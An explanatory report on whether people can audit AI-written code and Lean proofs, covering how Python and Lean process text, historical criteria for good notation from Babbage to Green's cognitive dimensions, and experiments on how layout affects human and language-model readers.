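# Human-readable and machine-optimised notation: can people still audit code and proofs written by AI?

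## How code and proofs are written, stored and checked

A notation is a system of marks with rules for combining them and for what they mean. Examples include school algebra, the general-purpose programming language Python, and Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. People have offered advice on good notation for two centuries, nearly always assuming that one person writes the text and another reads it. AI systems now write much of the world's new code and many formal proofs, which are proofs written in a language such as Lean. Someone may still want to audit that output, which means reviewing a program or proof to establish what it does or claims and decide whether to accept it. The notation partly determines how hard the audit is.

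A program or proof takes several forms between its author and the machine, and the text an auditor reads is one of them. Each conversion loses something. A two-line function and a two-step theorem show what is lost.

### From a Python function to bytecode

Python's own documentation uses this function as an example. It takes a list and returns the list's length.

```
def myfunc(alist):
    return len(alist)
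```

Python's *Compiler design*, a guide for the people who maintain the language, describes the steps from such text to something that runs. First, a tokenizer splits the characters into the units of Python's grammar: `def`, `myfunc`, an opening parenthesis, `alist` and so on, eleven in all, plus a few invisible ones that record where lines end and where the indented block starts and stops. Programmers call these units tokens, but "lexical tokens" avoids confusion with the tokens of a language model. The tokenizer discards spacing within a line, so `len( alist )` and `len(alist)` yield the same lexical tokens. It also discards comments, so a note that the list holds one entry per patient, which an auditor would want to know, would be missing from every later step.

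A parser then builds the abstract syntax tree (AST), which keeps the structure of the program and drops its layout. In outline:

```
FunctionDef 'myfunc'
    argument 'alist'
    Return
        Call
            function: Name 'len'
            argument: Name 'alist'
```

The tree omits the parentheses and the colon because its structure carries the same information. It keeps names. It also keeps the docstring, a string at the head of a function that describes it, because the parser treats it as part of the program. Python's *ast*, the documentation for the module that exposes these trees, warns that turning a tree back into text may not reproduce the original. The module can also compare two trees and find them equal even if their source files differ in whitespace. The documentation points tools that must preserve formatting to LibCST, a separate parser whose trees keep all of it.

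Finally the compiler flattens the tree into a sequence of instructions, works out which instruction can follow which, applies some optimisations and emits bytecode, the code that Python's interpreter executes. After one bookkeeping instruction, `myfunc` comes down to this:

```
LOAD_GLOBAL   1 (len + NULL)
LOAD_FAST     0 (alist)
CALL          1
RETURN_VALUE
```

These instructions fetch whatever the name `len` currently refers to, fetch the function's local variable number 0, call the first with the second as its argument, and return the result. The nesting of the tree has become an order of execution. The instructions contain numbers, and the tool that prints the listing looks up the names shown in brackets to help the reader.

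A language model's tokenizer divides the same source text differently, into tokens. A token is the piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads or writes in one step. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) describes the usual methods, which start with single characters or bytes and learn from a large body of text which neighbours to merge into longer fragments, based on frequency rather than grammar. Python divides `x+1` into the same three lexical tokens with or without spaces, but a space can change how a model's tokenizer divides code. In one of the paper's examples, the tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot made `factorial` a single token, and the model, which had been translating the program wrongly, then translated it correctly.

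Mismatches like this are common. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) examined 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and found that punctuation sat in the middle of a longer token at least half the time for every tokenizer except that of Gemma, Google's family of open models, where the figure was about 17%. A model's tokens keep the comments and spacing that a compiler's lexical tokens omit. But unlike lexical tokens, they often start or end at points that mean nothing in the language's grammar, so the model has to learn the real boundaries from its training.

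### From a Lean theorem to a kernel check

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. It keeps the text that people type well apart from the object that it checks. A small theorem from Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, shows the separation. If *a* is at most *b*, and *b* is at most *c*, then *a* is at most *c* + 1. With the hypotheses renamed, the Lean version reads:

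```
theorem two_steps (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) :
    a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

Everything before `:=` is part of the formal statement. `Nat` means the natural numbers, `hab` and `hbc` name the two hypotheses, and the conclusion follows the last colon. The formal statement also includes the definitions it relies on, here those of `Nat`, `≤` and `+`, because changing any of them would change the theorem's meaning.

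The text after `by` is the tactic script, the commands that a person or a model types to build the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* describes tactics as programs that modify a proof state, which is a list of goals still to prove, each with the facts available for proving it. This proof starts with one goal, *a* ≤ *c* + 1, and the available facts are `hab` and `hbc`. The `have` command uses transitivity to add another fact, `hac`. The `exact` command then closes the goal with a lemma from Lean's library that anything at most *c* is also at most *c* + 1. This leaves no goals, so the script is complete.

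Running the script produces a proof term, the complete derivation. Lean's developers call this conversion elaboration. Leaving out some detail, the term is:

```
fun a b c hab hbc =>
  (fun hac => Nat.le_succ_of_le hac) (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

The term above is a program that takes three numbers and two proofs and returns a proof that *a* ≤ *c* + 1. Lean rests on a correspondence between logic and programming, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proof that P implies Q, for example, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Elaboration removes the script's tactics and line breaks. It also adds detail to the full term by specifying which numbers each lemma applies to, which the script had left Lean to work out.

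The kernel, the small trusted part of Lean, then checks the term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, the decisive step is to compute the term's type and test whether it equals, by definition, the type that the theorem declares. For `two_steps`, applying `Nat.le_trans` to `hab` and `hbc` gives a proof of *a* ≤ *c*. Applying the other lemma to that proof gives a proof that *a* is at most the successor of *c*, which is *c* + 1 by definition, so the types match. Inside a term, the kernel identifies a hypothesis by its position, counting back through the enclosing functions, so renaming `hab` and `hbc` to `x7` and `x8` would not affect the check.

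Many other terms would pass. Replacing `hac` with its proof gives `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)`. Logicians call an intermediate claim like `hac` a cut, and this shorter version is the cut-free form. Aryal observes that naming the claim makes the term slightly larger, because the proof uses it only once. The claim is there to help a reader. The single word `omega`, a tactic that settles linear arithmetic automatically, could also replace the whole script. Any proof of a theorem will do, unlike a program, which has to return the right number. According to *Tactic Proofs*, there is no technical reason to prefer any of these terms to the others.

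This arrangement means that people don't have to trust the tactics. If `omega` has a bug, the worst outcome is a confusing error message, because the kernel would reject a bad term. The kernel is also small enough for others to reimplement, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that people stop depending on the rest of Lean only if they export the proof to an outside checker, since a proof checked only inside Lean also depends on the parser and the elaborator.

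Lean keeps the human-readable material alongside the proof term but does not use it to check the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the parser saves enough to reconstruct the source file, including whitespace, and that the elaborator fills a separate table linking each piece of text to its types and proof states. An editor uses this table to show a reader what remains to be proved at any line.

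### Three meanings of "machine-optimised"

A machine-optimised form is a way of writing code or proofs chosen to suit a machine, regardless of how easily people can read it. The term covers three aims.

One aim of machine-optimised notation is to use fewer tokens, since a language model does a round of computation for each token it reads or writes. In *AI Coders Are Among Us*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for features of Python that serve only human readers, such as line breaks, indentation, spaces around operators and the colon after a function's header, and built SimPy, a version of Python without most of them. In SimPy, the function `myfunc` loses its colon, its indentation and the parentheses around its parameter, and gains single-token markers for where the definition starts and where its body starts and ends. With GPT-4's tokenizer, SimPy needed 10.4% fewer tokens than Python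 for the same code.

Another aim is to make programs run faster. Compilers have traditionally done this, as have programmers who write awkward code for speed. SimPy does not make programs run faster, because a SimPy program has the same AST as its Python counterpart and so is the same program once parsed.

The remaining aim is to make checking faster or simpler. Lean's core language has no pattern matching and no recursive definitions, which helps to keep the kernel small. This simplicity can conflict with fast execution. When a function calls itself, Lean sends the compiler a version with the recursion intact, because compiled code must perform predictably, and sends the kernel a version that builds the recursion out of a few primitive operations. For functions with a less regular pattern of recursion, the kernel's version may include a proof that some quantity shrinks at every call. That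 version is often slow to evaluate in the kernel, so making checking simpler can also make it slower.

Saving tokens can also increase the work of checking. `omega` is about as short as a tactic script gets, but the kernel must check its answer. Each call therefore adds a justification, which Aryal calls a certificate, to the proof term. For a theorem as small as `two_steps`, this certificate is much larger than two lemmas. Anyone who calls a form machine-optimised should specify the machine and the job it is optimised for.

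### Three questions for an audit

An auditor may want to know quite different things about the same text.

1. Does it pass the check? For a proof, this asks whether the kernel accepts the term as a proof of the formal statement, and from which axioms. For a program, it asks whether the code compiles and passes its tests.
2. What exactly does it claim or do? For a proof, this asks what the formal statement says once the reader has followed its definitions, and whether that is the claim anyone had in mind. For a program, it asks what results and side effects the code produces on every input it may meet.
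3. Why does it work? This asks for the ideas that make the statement true or the program correct, in a form that would let a reader explain it, adapt it or repair it.

Machines check whether a proof or program passes, and they do this extremely well for proofs. Passing is weaker evidence that a program is correct, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

Lean's kernel can accept a proof even when the theorem doesn't mean what it seems to. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* lists three things the kernel does not check: whether the theorem is useful, whether its hypotheses can be satisfied, and whether its definitions capture the intended meaning. A programmer might prove that a sorting function returns a list of the same length as its input, and the kernel would accept the proof even if the function didn't sort. Unsatisfiable hypotheses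 are worse, because anything can be proved from them. For example, the kernel will accept a proof that *a* equals 17 if the theorem assumes that *a* < *a*. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also considers authors who deliberately deceive readers, either by changing a definition deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look, or by using look-alike characters to disguise a changed definition.

Programs, including `myfunc`, have the same weakness. The bytecode of `myfunc` looks up what `len` refers to each time the function is called. If the surrounding file defines its own `len`, `myfunc` does something different even though its text hasn't changed. An auditor may therefore have to read a good deal of other code to find out what a piece of code does.

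The versions of `two_steps` (the script with `hac`, the cut-free form and the single word `omega`) all pass the check and prove the same statement. They differ only in how much a reader can learn from them about why it is true. The script with `hac` gives the argument in the order a person would explain it. A reader of `omega` learns that the fact is routine arithmetic, which is adequate here but would be much less so for a theorem that somebody hoped to learn from.

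Lean files help auditors by keeping a theorem's statement separate from its proof. LambdaClass advises readers to start with the statement and read the proof only if they care why it holds. Ordinary code seldom allows this. `myfunc` doesn't state its purpose separately from its instructions, so unless someone has written a specification, the auditor must infer what it does from the instructions. Readable notation therefore matters more for code than for the body of a proof, at least to an auditor who only wants to know what they are accepting.

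Most advice on notation assumes that the author has the same limits as the reader. A person who names a claim `hac`, or notes what a list contains, does so partly because they will have to reread the text in six months. An AI system doesn't have this reason to write helpful names and comments, and it can produce text faster than anyone can read it. OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics alone holds 524 projects and, by Aryal's account, 26 million lines of Lean. Some developers conclude that people should give up reading code. Anyone who disagrees has to rely on criteria devised for human authors to make AI-written text readable.

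## Criteria for good notation, from Babbage to the cognitive dimensions

Charles Babbage (1791–1871), the British mathematician best known for designing calculating machines, was among the first to write down rules for notation. His essay *On the influence of signs in mathematical reasoning*, which he read in Cambridge in 1821 and published in 1827, examines how symbols help people to reason. He added more rules in an 1830 encyclopaedia entry. When the logician Augustus De Morgan surveyed the subject in 1842, that entry was the only modern work on notation in general that he knew of.

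### Babbage and the reader's memory

Babbage gave advice on notation in several works. *Babbage's Guidelines for the Design of Mathematical Notations* (Dutz and Schlimm, 2021) collects it under ten headings of its own: conciseness, simplicity, univocity (one sign for one thing), mnemonics, iconicity, analogy, modularity, generality, symmetry of symbols and symmetry of structure. Nearly all of the advice rests on the observation that readers have less attention for the argument when they must work to remember what a sign means.

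Babbage's best example comes from a textbook by Newton. Two bodies move in the same direction, B sets off first, and A chases it. Newton lets A cover a distance *c* in time *f* and B cover a distance *d* in time *g*. The gap between them is *e*, and *h* is the difference between their starting times. Babbage wrote *v* and *v*′ for the two velocities, *s* for the gap and *t* for B's head start. Here is how far A travels before it catches B, in each set of letters:

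```
Newton's letters:     x = (ceg + cdh) / (cg − df)
Babbage's letters:    x = v (s + tv′) / (v − v′)
```

The two formulas are equal, and a machine would accept either, but a reader can see the reasoning in the second. The lead that B has built up when A sets off is *s* + *tv*′, and A closes it at a speed of *v* − *v*′. Dividing the lead by this speed gives the duration of the chase, and multiplying that by *v* gives the distance A travels. A reader of the first formula has to look up six letters before seeing any of this.

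Babbage extended the advice from letters to shapes. He admired the signs > and <, whose wide end always faces the larger quantity, and =, whose two halves match. In his notation for machinery, he chose an arrow to show how one part drives another, because engineers already drew arrows for the direction of motion.

He also wanted related quantities to have related names. Suppose that a problem involves two straight lines, and someone needs the height at which they cross:

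```
First line       Second line       Height of the crossing
y = ax + b       y = a′x + b′      (ab′ − a′b) / (a − a′)
y = ax + b       y = cx + d        (ad − cb) / (a − c)
```

In the top row, every *a* is a slope and every *b* is a height, however many lines the problem involves. In the bottom row, the reader must remember that *c* is a slope and *d* is not. Babbage thought it even worse to write the lines as *y* = *ax* + α and *y* = *bx* + β, because the matching letters suggest a link between a line's slope and its height that doesn't exist. A programmer makes the same mistake by naming a variable `total` when it holds an average. Such a misleading name is worse for an auditor than an uninformative one, because it can lead to a wrong conclusion instead of just slowing the audit.

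Some of the rules help people make discoveries as well as read expressions. By analogy with *x*² for *x* times *x*, Babbage wrote *f*²(*x*) for *f*(*f*(*x*)). The law of exponents then became *f*ⁿ⁺ᵐ(*x*) = *f*ⁿ*f*ᵐ(*x*). This notation led him to ask what *f*ⁿ would mean for other values of *n*, and he could find the answers from the same law. Setting *n* to 0 makes *f*⁰ the operation that changes nothing, and setting *n* to 1 and *m* to −1 makes *f*⁻¹ the function that *f* undoes. Modularity, the rule that each part of an expression should be usable separately, was one of his reasons for preferring Leibniz's *d* in calculus to Newton's dots. A mathematician can detach the *d* from the quantity it acts on and reason about it alone, which is hard to do with a dot.

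Dutz and Schlimm acknowledge that the guidelines conflict. Babbage advised writers to indicate an operation instead of carrying it out, so that a reader can see in the result how the writer reached it. Yet he also preferred the shorter √((*a* − *x*)² + *b*²) to √((*a* + *x*)² − 4*ax* + *b*²), which preserves more of the working. He said the choice depends on the writer's purpose. Someone writing `two_steps` must likewise choose whether to keep the intermediate claim `hac` or fold it into a shorter term.

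Babbage divided the use of symbols into three stages: translating a problem into notation, manipulating the notation, and translating the result back into ordinary language. He thought people had neglected the last stage most. An auditor who works out what a formal statement means is carrying out that stage, often without having seen anyone translate the problem into notation.

Babbage invented his machine notation because he himself could not trace the movement of each part of his calculating engine back to its source. In *On a method of expressing by signs the action of machinery* (1826), he called ordinary language "far too diffuse" for this. He wanted signs that were easy to learn and remember, since he would have to return to the drawings himself. Dutz and Schlimm point out that these requirements assume human perception, memory and attention, and that a notation for machines to process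 would have other constraints.

In 1831 Babbage tried to test one criterion, how little a page tires the eye. He published tables of logarithms in different combinations of coloured ink and paper and invited readers to work out which was least tiring. For his own tables he chose black ink on bright yellow paper, a combination that a modern historian found slightly dazzling.

### Whitehead, Iverson and one line of APL

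The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead gave the best-known argument for good notation in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He wrote that it relieves the brain of unnecessary work and so frees people to concentrate on harder problems. *On notation*, an essay on what notations are for, starts from his remark that symbols let people make steps in reasoning "almost mechanically by the eye". For example, a pupil who turns 3*x* + 5 = 20 into 3*x* = 15 moves the 5 across and changes its sign without thinking about what *x* stands for. Whitehead held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them.

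This makes each step quick for an auditor to check, but an auditor who can check every step without thinking about *x* can also finish without noticing that the equation described the wrong problem. Lean's kernel is the extreme case of Whitehead's idea, since it checks the steps without understanding them.

The computer scientist Kenneth Iverson began his Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (1979), by quoting Whitehead. He observed that mathematical notation is concise but that its meaning varies with the topic and the author. Programming languages are unambiguous and a computer can run them, but he found most of them poor tools for thinking. He wanted one language with both sets of advantages and proposed APL, which began as a notation for writing and teaching and became a programming language only after several years of use.

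Iverson listed five properties of good notation, besides being executable and general-purpose:

- It is easy to express whatever arises in a problem.
- It is suggestive, meaning that an expression from one problem suggests useful expressions for others.
- It subordinates detail.
- It is economical, with a small vocabulary and simple grammar.
- It lends itself to formal proof.

A single line of APL illustrates them all. The indented line is the program and 15 is its result.

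```
      +/⍳5
15
```

The sign `⍳` produces the whole numbers up to its argument, here 1 2 3 4 5. The slash places the function on its left between the elements on its right, so `+/` adds them up. The Python equivalent is `sum(range(1, 6))`.

Iverson's problem was to count atoms stacked in a triangle, with one in the top row and five in the bottom. The total is `+/⍳5`. If the atoms form a tetrahedron, its layers contain 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 atoms. These are running totals, which APL produces with a backslash in place of the slash, so adding two characters generalises the expression to `+/+\⍳5`, which gives all 35 atoms.

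The line is suggestive because it can lead a reader to try other functions in place of `+`. With multiplication, `×/⍳5` gives 120, the factorial of 5. The original line subordinates detail because the programmer writes no loop, counter or running total. It is economical because APL builds "the sum of the first *N* numbers" from `+`, `/` and `⍳`, which are all useful elsewhere, and needs no special sign for it.

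For the last property, Iverson proved that the sum of the first *N* numbers is *N*(*N* + 1)/2. The argument, slightly tidied, goes like this:

```
+/⍳N
+/⌽⍳N                     order does not affect a sum
((+/⍳N)+(+/⌽⍳N))÷2        the average of two equal numbers
(+/(⍳N)+(⌽⍳N))÷2          add the two lists pair by pair
(+/N⍴N+1)÷2               every pair comes to N+1
((N+1)×N)÷2               multiplication is repeated addition
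```

The sign `⌽` reverses a list, and `N⍴N+1` means *N* copies of *N* + 1. For *N* = 5, adding the lists 1 2 3 4 5 and 5 4 3 2 1 item by item gives 6 6 6 6 6. Each line has the same value as the line above it, for the reason on its right. A reader can also run all six lines with *N* set to 5 and get 15 every time, which is not possible with traditional mathematical notation. This check would expose many kinds of mistake, though it would not prove the theorem.

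### Green's cognitive dimensions

Babbage and Iverson both described what makes a notation good, but the psychologist Thomas Green doubted that any notation is good in itself. In *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations* (1989), he argued that every notation makes some information easy to see and obscures the rest, so people can judge it only for particular tasks. He also argued that they must judge it together with its environment, meaning the editor, paper or other medium in which they use it.

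His example was a system that let people who had difficulty typing dictate programs in Pascal. The speech recogniser worked fairly well, but it relied on Pascal's grammar to interpret speech, so the program had to be grammatically correct at every moment during dictation. Hardly anyone can compose Pascal that way. People write a bit in the middle, realise that they need another variable, and go back to declare it. The system failed, although neither Pascal nor the recogniser was defective.

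Green proposed a shared vocabulary for such problems, the cognitive dimensions, though his early papers described only a few of them. Green and Petre's *Usability Analysis of Visual Programming Environments* (1996) applied the vocabulary to two commercial languages in which the programmer draws a diagram of how data flows. Blackwell (2000) writes in *Dealing with New Cognitive Dimensions* that the vocabulary had 13 terms by then, and that nobody claimed the list was complete. Jakubovic, Edwards and Petricek (2023) have since proposed a companion set for whole programming systems, including their debuggers and other tools. Ten of the original dimensions matter most for an audit.

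*Visibility* is how easily a reader can find the relevant part of a text and bring it into view. A printed Lean script has poor visibility because it doesn't show the proof states between its commands. Visibility is much better in an editor that displays them.

*Hidden dependencies* are links between parts that the text doesn't show. Green's example was a spreadsheet:

```
A    22.45
B    = sin(A/2)
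C    = B*B
```

In a spreadsheet where cell C uses B and B uses A, changing A changes C, even though C's formula doesn't mention A. Nothing in A shows that another cell uses it. A reader can trace C back to A by following one formula to the next, which is tedious but certain to work. Finding everything that uses A means searching the whole sheet. Green cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet users spent 42% of their time moving the cursor, mainly to inspect other cells. He concluded that people should be able to follow every dependency that matters to them in both directions, with tools to help. An auditor of a theorem mostly needs to trace backwards, to the definitions underneath it. Someone who plans to change one of those definitions needs to find everything that depends on it, which is harder.

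*Role-expressiveness* is how easily a reader can tell what each part is for. In `two_steps`, the word `have` marks *a* ≤ *c* as an intermediate result. The cut-free term relies on the same fact without marking it.

*Closeness of mapping* is how closely the notation resembles its subject. The statement `a ≤ c + 1` looks much like the arithmetic it describes. The bytecode instruction `LOAD_FAST 0` reflects how an interpreter works, and looks little like the list of patients the function is counting.

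*Consistency* is how much of the rest of a notation a reader can guess after learning part of it. Someone who has met `Nat.le_trans`, Lean's lemma for chaining two "at most" comparisons, can guess that `Nat.lt_trans` chains two "less than" comparisons.

*Diffuseness* is the amount of text a notation needs to express something, and its opposite is terseness. APL is terse, and SimPy is a little less diffuse than Python when measured in GPT-4 tokens.

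*Error-proneness* is how readily a notation leads people into mistakes. Python's `range(1, 6)` stops at 5. Programmers who want the numbers 1 to 5 regularly forget this and write `range(1, 5)`, which leaves out the 5 but looks sensible to a reviewer.

*Viscosity* is resistance to change. If an author has numbered a document's sections by hand, inserting a section near the beginning means correcting every later number and every reference to one. *Premature commitment* is having to decide something before the necessary information is available. The people dictating Pascal, for example, had to name their variables before they had worked out which ones they needed.

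*Secondary notation* is any cue outside the formal meaning, such as layout, colour or comments. It can help a reader greatly, but it can also mislead, because the machine ignores it. Someone glancing at the Python expression `1+2 * 3` may take the tight spacing as a grouping and expect 9, but Python multiplies first and returns 7. Similarly, a comment can be wrong without causing an error. An auditor therefore has to treat secondary notation as an unchecked claim about the program.

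### Why the criteria conflict

Improving a notation on one dimension often makes it worse on another. APL gains its economy partly by giving most symbols two meanings. `⌽⍳5` reverses the list 1 2 3 4 5, but `2⌽⍳5` rotates it by two places to give 3 4 5 1 2. Iverson defended this practice by arguing that the two meanings are often related, as they are for the minus sign, which people use for both subtraction and negation. Babbage called it "particularly unphilosophical" to use one sign for different operations. Giving a symbol two meanings leaves readers with fewer symbols to learn, but they have to work out which meaning applies each time.

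APL's grammar involves a similar trade-off. Every function takes the whole expression to its right as its right-hand argument, with no exception for multiplication. The rule is very consistent, but it gives `2×3+4` the value 14, where school arithmetic gives 10. Similarly, `-/⍳5` comes to 3 because APL works out 1 − (2 − (3 − (4 − 5))), whereas an outsider who subtracts from left to right gets −13. This is convenient for APL programmers because it makes `-/` an alternating sum, but an outsider can misread the line without suspecting a mistake.

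Whitehead also saw the problem. *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991), a history of notation from hieroglyphics to APL, quotes his remark that "nothing is more incomprehensible than symbolism we do not understand". Iverson partly addressed this in his lecture by distinguishing the difficulty of learning a notation from the difficulty of mastering its implications. He suggested that a suggestive notation may seem hard because it presents so many properties to explore. That is a fair reply for `+/⍳5`, which takes a minute to learn, but not for `-/⍳5`, where the newcomer's difficulty comes from an old habit.

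Terse notation is most useful to people who read it often. A team that works in APL every day soon makes up for the effort of learning it, but an outside auditor who sees one APL program a year would spend less effort overall on a longer Python version.

Abstraction creates another conflict. Green discusses word-processor style sheets, which can define the appearance of all headings in one place. Changing the definition changes every heading, so viscosity is low. But one style can inherit from another, and a style's definition doesn't show which others depend on it, so style sheets also create hidden dependencies. The same trade-off occurs on a far larger scale in libraries of code and mathematics, where a formal statement can be one line long because its definitions are somewhere else.

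How much each dimension matters also depends on the task. Green was mainly interested in people designing things. They plan as they go and constantly revise, so viscosity is a serious fault for them. An auditor who only has to accept or reject a text can ignore viscosity but should care a great deal about hidden dependencies. Viscosity matters again if the audit leads to a repair.

### How a notation gets adopted

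These criteria explain why one notation might serve people better than another, but they are less good at explaining which one people end up using. In *How Notations Evolve*, Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared the histories of many notations. They started with music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, and added others, including sign-language writing, the text format Markdown and juggling notation, until further cases produced few new patterns. They worked mainly from existing histories and consulted original documents to see what early versions looked like.

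The comparison produced 33 patterns, which the team grouped into three social stages. First, someone invents a notation and tries it out. Then it spreads, and groups adapt it in different ways. Finally, committees, textbooks and software fix a standard form, which becomes hard to change.

Rival notations compete in the middle stage, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that social power as well as usability decides which one wins. Their clearest example is the equals sign. Robert Recorde introduced = in 1557, and Descartes later used a different symbol, roughly a reversed ∝. A mathematician's choice between them depended largely on how close he lived to Descartes. Babbage admired = for its matching halves, but the historian Florian Cajori credits its eventual victory to the prestige of Leibniz, who favoured it.

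Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations about particles, have a similar history. Two physicists in Japan, Koba and Takeda, devised diagrams for the same purpose at about the same time. Feynman's version prevailed. He was famous, and powerful American institutions such as Princeton backed his version.

The evidence is interpretive. It makes a good case that prestige affected particular contests between notations, but it can't measure by how much, because we can't observe how those contests would have gone without it. Zhang and colleagues present their patterns as a first step. Still, Babbage's career fits the finding. He believed that Leibniz's calculus notation was better than Newton's and gave reasons, but British universities went on examining students in Newton's notation. Babbage and his friends had to found a society and translate continental textbooks to change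 this.

The study also found the conflict between experts and outsiders well beyond APL. People abbreviate the things they write often, which is how + developed from a word for "and". This saves experts effort but can make the notation harder for newcomers. SignWriting, a notation for sign languages, at first included a stick figure of the signer's body. Deaf users felt strongly that they didn't need the figure, and it was dropped. Hearing parents of deaf children preferred the fuller version for learning. An auditor new to a field is in much the same position as these parents.

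Conventions can also become rules. Most programming languages ignored indentation, which made it secondary notation. Python, following an earlier language called ABC, made it part of the grammar, so a block's indentation can't disagree with its meaning. A language can make a helpful cue trustworthy by enforcing it.

Zhang and colleagues observe that current AI systems depend on established notations and reinforce them. A model trained on existing code and mathematics therefore learns the notations that prevailed over their rivals, whatever their advantages and defects.

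### Criteria for writers and criteria for readers

Babbage usually had a reader in mind and Green usually had a designer, but neither needed to separate the two strictly, because people who write code or mathematics also reread it. The difference matters when the author is an AI system and the auditor is a person. The table sorts the main criteria by who benefits when a notation meets them. This sorting is our own inference from the definitions and is not based on any experiment.

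| Criterion | Whom it serves | Benefit to people | With an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low viscosity | Writer | Revising takes less effort | Could become idle, as a model can rewrite a whole file |
| Little premature commitment | Writer | Decisions can wait | Could become idle if the model revises its drafts |
| Ease of expressing what arises in a problem | Writer | Fewer awkward workarounds | Could become idle if the model copes with awkwardness |
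| Visibility | Reader | Relevant parts are easy to find | Still needed |
| Role-expressiveness, including visible intermediate steps | Reader | The purpose of each part is clear | Still needed |
| Secondary notation | Reader | Structure and intent are easier to grasp | Still needed, and needs checking |
| Mnemonic names and matching symbols | Both | Less to remember, now and on rereading | Only the reader's reason is certain to remain |
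| Visible dependencies | Both | Safer changes and easier tracing | Still needed for tracing |
| Closeness of mapping | Both | Easier translation into symbols and back | Still needed for translating back |
| Consistency | Both | Less to learn and more to guess correctly | Still needed |
| Low error-proneness | Both | Fewer slips and fewer misreadings | Misreadings remain even if slips become rare |
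| Terseness | Both, up to a point | Less to write and more visible at a glance | The writer's saving is in tokens, and can conflict with the reader's |
| Suggestivity and analogy | Both | New ideas and easier learning | Still useful to anyone who wants to learn from the text |
| Amenability to formal proof | Both | Steps that people can justify and check | Less urgent for a reader if a kernel does the checking |

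The criteria most at risk are those that help both writer and reader. If an AI system gains nothing from helpful names, readers will get them only when its training or instructions happen to call for them.

"Could become idle" is a conjecture, however, because a model working on a large program also reads existing code, including its own earlier output, and may benefit from some of the same features as a person. Experiments on layout and names have begun to test which ones. Premature commitment may also matter more to a model than the table suggests, because a language model writes its tokens in order. Unless it can go back and edit, it is in much the same position as the people dictating Pascal.

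A criterion that no longer matters to the writer can still affect the reader. When a program is viscous, or hard to change, a person has a reason to keep each change small. A model can replace 300 lines about as readily as it can correct one, and the auditor must then read all 300.

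## Which readable features help people and which help language models

In experiments, layout helped people follow nested code but made little difference to language models. People and models both did better with accurate names, and a false name could lead a model to a wrong answer. Convoluted structure caused errors in both, though it affected the strongest models much less.

The comparison is rough. Most of the experiments gave people and models different tasks, and all of them used code, so they apply to Lean proofs only by analogy. They also lag behind current models, since the most capable model in any of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

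### Layout

Java, unlike Python, ignores indentation, so researchers can remove it without changing what a program does. In the Java-like code below, shown with and without indentation, `i` and `j` are both 5.

```
if (i != j) {               if (i != j) {
    if (j > 10) {           if (j > 10) {
        print("A");         print("A");
    } else {                } else {
        print("B");         print("B");
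    }                       }
} else {                    } else {
    print("C");             print("C");
}                           }
```

Both versions print C. On the left, a reader who sees that the first condition is false can skip straight to the `else` that lines up with it. On the right, the two `else` lines look the same, so the reader has to match brackets to find which one belongs to the first condition.

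*Indentation in Source Code* (Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time that extra work takes. Ten students and ten professional developers each read twelve longer programs of this kind, half of them indented. Each program had 48 lines, made up almost entirely of conditions and print statements. The researchers timed how long each person took to say correctly what a program would print. The average was 48 seconds with indentation and 134 seconds without. The professionals were not reliably faster than the students.

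The team also varied how much of each program a reader could skip. With indentation, people took 60 seconds when they had to check every condition and 39 seconds when they could skip whole branches. Without indentation, they took about 145 seconds in both cases, which suggests that they couldn't tell what was safe to skip. But skipping can't fully explain the benefit of indentation, which more than halved the time even when there was nothing to skip.

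Half of the programs also had brackets around the body of each condition. Participants rated these programs as slightly less demanding, but the brackets made no reliable difference to how long they took. Programmers' opinions about what helps them read code are evidently not a safe substitute for measurements.

These results are unusually clear for this subject. Morzeck and colleagues list 12 earlier experiments on indentation, starting in 1974, most of which detected no effect. Bauer and colleagues (*Indentation*, 2019) tracked the eye movements of 22 people as they worked out what snippets of Java would print. The depth of indentation affected neither their understanding nor their visual effort.

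Morzeck and colleagues think that many of the earlier experiments used programs that were too hard. If people are struggling to understand a sorting algorithm, the time they lose to poor layout is hard to detect among much larger differences. For the same reason, Morzeck and colleagues expect indentation to matter much less in real code than in their own artificial programs. One earlier experiment that did find an effect used a task close to an audit. Albayrak and Davenport (2010) asked 88 first-year students to look for bugs in about 100 lines of Java, and faulty indentation reduced the number of bugs found by 25%.

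A language model receives a program as a sequence of tokens, in which nothing lines up. For a model, the example above could just as well be a single line:

```
if(i!=j){if(j>10){print("A");}else{print("B");}}else{print("C");}
```

In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compressed the code for 1,317 programming tasks in four languages by removing line breaks, indentation and spaces wherever the language's grammar allowed. In each task, a model had to fill a gap in the middle of a program, and tests checked whether the completed program worked. The table shows averages over ten models, calculated from the results for each model.

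| Language | Solved with formatting | Solved without formatting | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 54.6% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| C# | 64.4% | 64.4% | 25.3% |
| Java | 55.6% | 57.5% | 34.9% |
| Python | 61.2% | 61.6% | 6.5% |

Removing formatting saved about 24.5% of tokens across all four languages. It saves little in Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the grammar, which is why SimPy's designers had to change the grammar. No model's score fell by more than 4.2 percentage points in any language, and none of the drops was statistically significant. A few models did significantly better without formatting. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 66.4% to 71.5% in Python.

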